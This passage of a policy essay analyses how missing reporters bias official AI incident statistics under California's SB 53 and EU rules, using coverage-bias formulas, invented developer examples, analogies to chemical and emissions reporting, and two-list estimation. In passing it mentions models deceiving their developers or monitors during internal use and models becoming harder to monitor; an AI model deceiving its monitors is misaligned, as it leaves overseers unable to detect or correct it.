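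Covering every modifier would take a lot of work. At 200 new Qwen derivatives a day, a rule requiring one short safety report for each would produce 73,000 reports a year. If each took two hours to write, modifiers would spend 146,000 hours on them. If officials spent ten minutes reading each report, they would need about 12,000 hours, which is a year's work for seven people, or about a fifth of the staff in the AI Office's model-evaluation unit. Most of the reports would describe models that almost nobody uses, and people who modify models for criminal purposes would not file any.

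This is a good argument against requiring reports on every modification, but a weaker one against requiring incident reports, since the pharmacy would have had to file only once, after the overdose. But a hobbyist who uploads a modified model can't see what happens to the downloaded copies any better than Alibaba can, so requiring uploaders to report would reveal little even if it were easy for them. The companies that put modified models into products are better able to report because they have the conversations and the customers' complaints.

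Recording a model's origin would take much less work than reporting on its safety. Hugging Face could require uploaders to name the parent model, which would take them a few seconds. Ajibode and colleagues suggest that software could fill in, or at least propose, missing details when someone uploads a model. A dishonest uploader could still name the wrong parent.

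## How missing reporters distort the industry-wide picture

Officials have already begun to describe AI incidents across the whole industry. On November 16, 2026, the AI Office gave the AI Act's Advisory Forum an overview of recent developments that included incidents, according to Uuk. California's first yearly report is due after January 1, 2027. Both the overview and the report rely largely on what some developers disclose. Their accuracy depends on how many developers are missing and how much they differ from those that report.

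### The formula for coverage bias

Survey statisticians have the same problem when a survey cannot reach part of the population. Suppose an industry has N developers and m of them are missing from the reports. The reporters have R incidents each on average, and the missing developers have M each. The true average for everyone, T, is all the incidents divided by all the developers:

T = [(N − m) × R + m × M] / N

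Subtracting this from the reporters' average leaves:

R − T = (m / N) × (R − M)

The coverage bias is the missing share multiplied by the average risk of reporters minus the average risk of missing developers. If the result is negative, the reports make the industry look safer than it is.

Hsia, Zhao and Town (2020), in *Estimating Undercoverage Bias of Internet Users*, applied the formula to a large US health survey. They wanted to know what would go wrong if the survey moved from the telephone to the web. The 2017 telephone survey had asked people whether they had used the internet in the past 30 days, and 15.0 percent of adults had not. A web survey would miss them:

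| Percent of adults with | Internet users | Non-users | Difference | Bias of a web survey, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair or poor health | 14.8 | 38.2 | −23.4 | −3.5 |
| A current smoking habit | 15.4 | 19.7 | −4.3 | −0.7 |
| Recent binge drinking | 18.6 | 9.0 | +9.6 | +1.4 |

The same people are missing from every row, but the survey would understate poor health and overstate binge drinking. Incident reports could also be wrong in both directions. Government tests found that leading Chinese models were less capable than American ones but refused fewer harmful requests, so reports that leave out the Chinese developers might overstate attacks that a model carries out on its own and understate misuse.

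A large missing share does not always cause a large bias. Almost half of people aged 75 or over did not use the internet, but leaving them out biased the binge-drinking estimate for that age group by only 0.3 points, because few people that age binge drink, whether or not they use the internet.

Hsia and colleagues could calculate the bias because the telephone survey reached the people a web survey would miss. An official working from incident reports knows R and perhaps m, but not M.

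### Ten invented developers

Suppose an industry has ten developers. Six must report and have 2 incidents each. The other four have 5 each and report nothing. The official count is 12, but there were 32 incidents, so the government sees 37.5 percent of them. The reported average is 2.0 and the true average is 3.2. The difference of −1.2 equals the share of developers that don't report times the difference between the two groups' averages, or 0.4 × (2 − 5).

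The result changes if the four missing developers have fewer incidents:

| Incidents at the four missing developers | True total | Share of incidents reported | True average | Bias of the reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 each | 32 | 37.5% | 3.2 | −1.2 |
| 2 each | 20 | 60% | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1 among all four | 13 | 92% | 1.3 | +0.7 |

In the middle row, the average is right, but the total is 8 too low. In the last row, the total is nearly complete, but the average is much too high. Officials need to decide which figure they want before they consider which developers are missing. The total matters for planning an emergency service, and the average matters for judging whether a typical developer is careful.

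A rate based on use often suits both purposes better, because a developer with few customers has little effect on it. Suppose the four missing developers handle only 2 percent of all AI use. Reporters have 10 incidents per billion hours of use, and the missing developers have 30. The bias is 0.02 × (10 − 30) = −0.4, so the true rate is 10.4. The missing developers' rate is three times as high as the reporters', but the reported rate is only about 4 percent too low. If many people use the missing developers' models, as American companies do with Chinese open-weight models, the missing share of use is larger, and so is the bias.

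### When the missing firms barely matter

Leaving out small emitters would create only a small gap in California's emissions data. The state's cap-and-trade program makes large emitters pay for their greenhouse gases and exempts firms that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year. Exempt firms still report their emissions, so researchers can measure their share of the total. Oumarou (2024), in *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity*, found that about 40 percent of firms were below the threshold between 2008 and 2021, and that they produced only 1.12 percent of the emissions.

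If the state had also exempted those firms from reporting, its emissions total would have been about 1 percent too low, but its average per firm would have been about 65 percent too high, because the remaining 60 percent of firms produced almost all the emissions.

The federal greenhouse gas reporting program has a wider gap. It generally requires reports from facilities that emit at least 25,000 tons a year. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *GHG Reporting Rule Proposal* (2025) cites an estimate that about 8,000 facilities and suppliers reported in 2023 and accounted for roughly 85 to 90 percent of US emissions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can work out that percentage because it estimates national emissions separately, largely from fuel use. No agency has a separate estimate of all AI incidents.

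Emissions thresholds also have the advantage of measuring what officials want to count, so a firm below the threshold is certain to be a small emitter. SB 53's thresholds measure training compute and revenue, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls below the compute threshold no matter how many incidents it is involved in.

A small gap is still plausible for some AI developers. A start-up that has trained a model but has no customers will have few incidents outside its own offices. A small gap is less plausible for a developer whose models people have downloaded millions of times.

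### Trends that come from the rules

Suppose one of the four missing developers trains a model above the compute threshold, and all five of its yearly incidents involve that model. The reported total rises from 12 to 17, an increase of 42 percent, while the true total stays at 32. A newspaper could then report a surge in AI accidents, although only one company's legal status had changed.

Several parts of SB 53 could have similar effects. Each row below starts with the same ten developers and 32 incidents:

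| What happens | Reported total | True total |
|---|---|---|
| One missing developer crosses the compute threshold | 12 → 17 | 32 |
| Two reporters follow a federal rule that sends no reports to California | 12 → 8 | 32 |
| One reporter's customers move to its smaller model, below the threshold, and have the same 2 incidents there | 12 → 10 | 32 |
| OES does not review four of the reports until after it publishes | 12 → 8, then 4 extra the next year | 32 |

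The yearly report in the last row counts incidents by the date OES reviewed them, so a busy December could move some of one year's incidents into the next year's count.

The Legislature could also change the figure by following the Department of Technology's advice on definitions. Lowering the compute threshold would probably be an improvement, but totals from before and after the change would not be comparable.

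Movement of customers can reverse a trend completely. Suppose models whose developers report have 1 incident for every 10 billion messages, and unreported models have 3:

| | Messages on reported models | Reported incidents | Messages on unreported models | Unreported incidents | All incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 80 billion | 8 | 20 billion | 6 | 14 |
| Year 2 | 50 billion | 5 | 50 billion | 15 | 20 |

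Reported incidents fall by 38 percent while actual incidents rise by 43 percent, even though no developer became less careful. The rates are invented, and if the unreported models were the safer ones, the move to them would reduce both figures. An official who saw only the reported incidents could not tell whether actual incidents had risen or fallen.

### What a threshold did to toxic chemical reports

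The clearest measured case of this distortion comes from the Toxics Release Inventory, a US scheme that since the late 1980s has required factories to publish their releases of toxic chemicals. A factory must report a chemical only if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. Researchers had cited a 45 percent fall in reported releases between 1988 and 1995 as evidence that publicity reduces pollution.

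Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, tested how much of such a fall could come from the reporting threshold itself. A factory that cuts its use of a solvent from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 can stop reporting, and its releases then disappear from the data, even though it may release almost as much as before. She used records from Massachusetts, which requires factories to report how much of each chemical they use and release, and asks them why they stopped reporting a chemical.

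An earlier version of her study, in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), reports 3,758 cases between 1990 and 1999 in which a factory reported a chemical one year and not the next. Giving a reason was optional, and factories did so in 1,271 cases. In 844 of those, or 66 percent, the factory still used the chemical but in an amount below the threshold. In only 60 had it eliminated the chemical without replacing it. Factories close to the threshold were the most likely to fall below it. For the cases without an answer, Bennear predicted the reason from the factory's distance from the threshold, its earlier releases, its industry and the year, and 72 percent appeared to have fallen below the threshold.

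She could not observe releases that were no longer reported, so she calculated a range. At one end, she assumed that a factory released nothing after it stopped reporting, as everyone who adds up the published data implicitly does. At the other, she assumed that its yearly releases stayed at the last amount it had reported. Under the second assumption, about 40 percent of the decline in Massachusetts came from the reporting threshold. When she sorted factories into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest, using the published data put them in the wrong group up to 45 percent of the time.

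Both figures are worst cases from one state. If the 40 percent applied to the whole country, the real national fall would have been 27 percent instead of 45 percent, still a large improvement.

The parallel with AI is close because both thresholds measure an input. Chemical use is a rough guide to releases, and training compute is a rough guide to danger. If a developer reduces its next training run from 1.05 × 10^26 operations to 9.5 × 10^25, SB 53's incident rules would not apply to that model, even though it may be just as risky.

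EPA's greenhouse gas data could soon contain a much larger false trend. In September 2025 the agency proposed ending reporting for 46 categories of emitters, according to an EPA (2026) fact sheet. In February 2026 it postponed the deadline for the 2025 data to October 30, and Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* noted that it had not yet finalized the rule. If it does, reported emissions will fall sharply even if actual emissions don't change.

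### Staying just below the line

A threshold can also change what companies do. Oumarou compared California firms in 2011, before cap-and-trade began, with firms in 2013, after it began. In 2013, many more firms were just below the 25,000-tonne threshold, and the number of firms dropped suddenly at that point. The cluster disappeared when he looked only at firms that had existed in 2011, so it consisted mostly of new entrants, probably because existing plants are expensive to rebuild and new ones can be designed to stay small.

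Other studies find clusters under different environmental thresholds:

- Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025), in *Size-Based Environmental Regulation*, examined permits for about 46,000 US facilities in nine states. Under the Clean Air Act, stricter rules usually apply to a facility that could emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year, and many facilities have permits for slightly less. The results are preliminary.
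- Marion and West (2023), in *Socioeconomic Disparities in Privatized Pollution Remediation*, studied toxic spills in Massachusetts, where the party responsible hires a contractor to score how severe the contamination is. The scores cluster just below the levels that determine government oversight.

These thresholds trigger costs or supervision, not just a duty to report, so companies have a stronger reason to stay below them than below SB 53's. The Massachusetts spills are the more worrying comparison because AI developers estimate their own training compute, and the European Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent. A model that took 1.3 × 10^25 operations could have an acceptable estimate of 9.1 × 10^24, below the EU threshold.

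AI companies may also find it easier than factories do to stay below a reporting threshold. A power plant lasts for decades, but a large developer trains new models every few months and chooses the size of each training run, so both established and new companies could adjust to the threshold.

There is no sign so far that developers have limited training compute to avoid a reporting threshold. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models were below 10^26 operations, but the company said that many used considerably less, and a developer avoiding the threshold would have little reason to stop far short of it. Nobody can run Oumarou's test on the whole industry, because it requires training compute figures for models both above and below a threshold, and neither California nor the EU routinely collects them for models below its own.

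### Silence and scrutiny

SB 53 does not ask developers to report a year without incidents, so OES cannot tell a clean record from a failure to look.

A small number of reports has also been hard to interpret in chemical regulation. In 2021 the EPA published the first results from a rule that required factories to report releases of 172 PFAS, which are long-lasting industrial chemicals. According to the campaign group EWG (2021), only 38 facilities had reported discharges, while there were almost 30,000 potential dischargers. EWG blamed an exemption for low concentrations, but some of the potential dischargers may have released no PFAS, and others may have ignored the rule. The count of 38 doesn't show how many facilities each explanation accounts for.

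The developers that worry officials most are also more likely to report nothing. Suppose a careful developer has 2 incidents a year and notices 90 percent of them, while a careless one has 5 and notices 20 percent. The careful developer reports 1.8 incidents a year on average, and the careless one reports 1. The chance that the careful developer reports nothing in a year is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. For the careless one it is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If the two kinds of developer are equally common, one that reports nothing is about 33 times as likely to be careless as careful.

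Incidents may become harder for all developers to detect. According to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November about reports that new frontier models are getting technically harder to monitor. If developers notice fewer of the incidents that happen, they will file fewer incident reports while the danger grows.

Those two companies received questions after disclosing incidents themselves, and every other developer could see that. A company that is unsure whether an event meets the legal definition now has a reason to decide that it does not. If this led the six hypothetical reporters to withhold a third of their incidents, the official total would fall from 12 to 8.

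Scrutiny can also raise the incident count for the companies that receive it. An official who asks OpenAI how many incidents it has had may learn of some that it had not reported, while a company nobody questions keeps its old figure. Something like this is visible in the Clean Air Act data, where Ozaltun and colleagues found that a combined measure of inspections, violations and penalties was about half a standard deviation higher for facilities above the threshold. Some of the extra violations may come from the extra inspections. A ranking of AI developers by reported incidents would have the same defect, and the most open company could easily have the highest count.

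### Stating who is covered

The easiest remedy is to state beside every industry-wide total how much of the industry it covers. The Census Bureau's *Coverage Rates Definitions* gives the share of people its surveys reach. In 2006, its main yearly survey covered 76.2 percent of people in "group quarters", such as college dormitories. The bureau warns that its estimates could be biased if the other 23.8 percent differ from the people it interviewed.

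A similar statement for the invented industry would list 12 incidents from six of about ten known developers, and add that those six handle about 70 percent of AI use (also an invented figure). Readers would then see that 12 is a minimum.

OES could produce part of this statement from its own files by counting the large frontier developers that send it internal-use summaries. It would have to look online for smaller frontier developers' transparency reports and get outside estimates for developers the law does not cover.

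The statement should also give the number of reports from the public and the number about models below the compute threshold, since OES may include both.

Officials can remove false trends by comparing the same developers in both years. Bennear did this with factories by limiting her main analysis to chemicals and industries that Massachusetts had covered from the start. In the invented industry, the six original reporters had 12 incidents in each year, so the apparent surge disappears.

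Outsiders can make this comparison when the data include names. EDGI's *Trends and Accountability in EPA Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program Data* (2026) uses EPA's records to trace where emissions occur and which parent companies are responsible. California will anonymize its yearly report, so only OES can make the comparison there.

Publishing the comparison could reveal one company's incident count. If OES reported 17 incidents in total and 12 from the same group of developers as before, anyone who knew which developer had joined could attribute the other five to it. OES could publish a range instead, or wait until at least two developers had joined.

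### Worst-case bounds

Officials can also publish the lowest and highest figures that are consistent with the reports. This works best for a share. Suppose one of the six invented reporters, or 17 percent, had its model weights stolen. Among all ten developers, the share could be as low as 10 percent, if none of the missing four had a theft, or as high as 50 percent, if all of them did. The width of that range, 40 points, equals the share of developers that did not report.

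A count has no natural maximum, so someone has to choose one. The lower bound is 12, which assumes no incidents at the missing developers. The upper bound depends on the cap:

| Assumed maximum at each missing developer | Range for all ten developers | Includes the true total of 32? |
|---|---|---|
| 2, the same as the reporters | 12 to 20 | No |
| 4, twice the reporters' figure | 12 to 28 | No |
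| 10, five times the reporters' figure | 12 to 52 | Yes |

A cap that seems generous can still be too low, so an agency should publish the cap and the reasons for it along with the range. If a developer stops reporting, officials could carry forward its last figure, as Bennear did for factories. That would not help with a developer that has never reported.

Wide ranges are unsatisfying, but they prevent false alarms. With a cap of 10, the range is 12 to 52 before the missing developer crosses the threshold and 17 to 47 afterwards. The second range falls entirely within the first, so nobody could conclude from them that incidents had risen. The range also narrows as coverage improves, so officials can use it to show what they would gain from a broader rule.

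### Comparing two lists

Researchers can estimate the size of a whole group from two incomplete lists of its members. Biologists estimate fish populations this way by catching some fish, marking and releasing them, and counting how many in the next catch are marked.

Suppose OES has 12 incident reports and a public database has 15 incidents of the same type, with 6 on both lists. The public list found 6 of the 12 official incidents, or half. If it finds half of all incidents, and it found 15, there must be 30. The general formula is the length of the first list times the length of the second, divided by the overlap:

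12 × 15 / 6 = 30

The two lists together contain 21 different incidents (12 + 15 − 6), so the estimate implies that 9 incidents are on neither list.

The method can count incidents at developers that never report, but only if the public list is as likely to include their incidents as those of developers that do report. In the invented industry, the public list included 6 of the reporters' 12 incidents and 9 of the missing developers' 20. Those shares are nearly equal, so the estimate of 30 is close to the true total of 32. If journalists had concentrated on the famous companies and found only 3 of the missing developers' 20, the public list would have 9 incidents and the estimate would be 12 × 9 / 6 = 18.

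The lists must also be independent, meaning that an incident's presence on one does not affect its chance of being on the other. This is unlikely with AI, because a company is more likely to report an incident once a newspaper has called about it, and signatories of the EU code agree to search media reports and incident databases for cases involving their models. This kind of dependence increases the overlap between the lists, which makes the estimate too low. If the overlap rose from 6 to 9 while the lists stayed the same length, the estimate would drop to 12 × 15 / 9 = 20, although there would still be 32 incidents.

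The estimate could also be too high if the two lists cover different kinds of incidents. OES might hear mainly about models deceiving their developers inside a company, while the database records injuries to the public. If only 3 incidents appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 60. Officials can reduce this error by estimating each type of incident separately, but each estimate would rest on very few cases.

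Comparing public incidents with official reports also requires deciding which entries describe the same incident. A public entry usually gives a company, a date and a description, but California will publish only anonymized totals. A researcher with a list of 15 public incidents and a California total of 12 could not tell how many were on both lists; the number could be anywhere from 0 to 12. OES could match the incidents itself and publish only the number that appear on both lists, which would identify no one. The AI Office could do the same with its serious-incident reports.

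OES may be able to start without an outside database by matching the reports it will hold from developers with those from the public about the same kinds of event. The Attorney General will have a third list, of warnings from employees. Many of those will be about risks, but any that describe an actual incident could help show how far the developer and public reports depend on each other.

Independent measurement would be better than another list of reports. *Emissions Dissonance* (2025) compares companies' reported greenhouse gas emissions with estimates from satellite images, and concludes that company reporting may be necessary but is unlikely ever to be a sufficient basis for policy. Satellites can photograph a power station whether or not its owner files a report, but AI incidents leave no comparable trace, so officials have to rely on people noticing them.

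### What public AI incident databases can supply

Several organizations already collect reports of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, groups news reports and public submissions into numbered incidents and records who allegedly developed the system, who used it and who was harmed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles.

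These databases don't apply the legal thresholds, so they are useful for tracking developers that official reports miss. For example, newspapers covered the attacks on South Korean banks, so a database could list them even though neither OES nor the AI Office was likely to receive a report. The databases also publish names and dates, so researchers can follow one developer over time.

Incident databases have considerable coverage bias of their own because they contain what journalists and volunteers notice, which favors famous companies, dramatic events and countries with an active press in languages the collectors read. They will seldom include an incident that stays inside a company, such as a model deceiving its monitors during internal use. A report may name the product that failed without naming the model inside it, and a modified copy of a model often can't be traced to the original.

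The entries also need sorting before anyone compares them with official reports. A database of AI harms may include wrongful arrests after a faulty face match, fraud with cloned voices and crashes of self-driving cars, few of which would be critical safety incidents under SB 53. If an analyst matched 12 official reports with 150 unsorted entries and found 6 in common, the formula would give an estimate of 300, inflated by events that fall outside the law's definition.

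A database's totals can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as more press interest or better search software. Like the official count, they should not be used to measure the trend.

Some incidents will be missing from both lists. The overdose in Lyon might be known only to the customer, the pharmacy and the hospital. If cases like hers have almost no chance of entering either list, the two-list formula will not count them. Finding them would require a source that does not depend on anyone suspecting AI, such as a sample of hospital records from doctors who ask poisoned patients where they got their advice.
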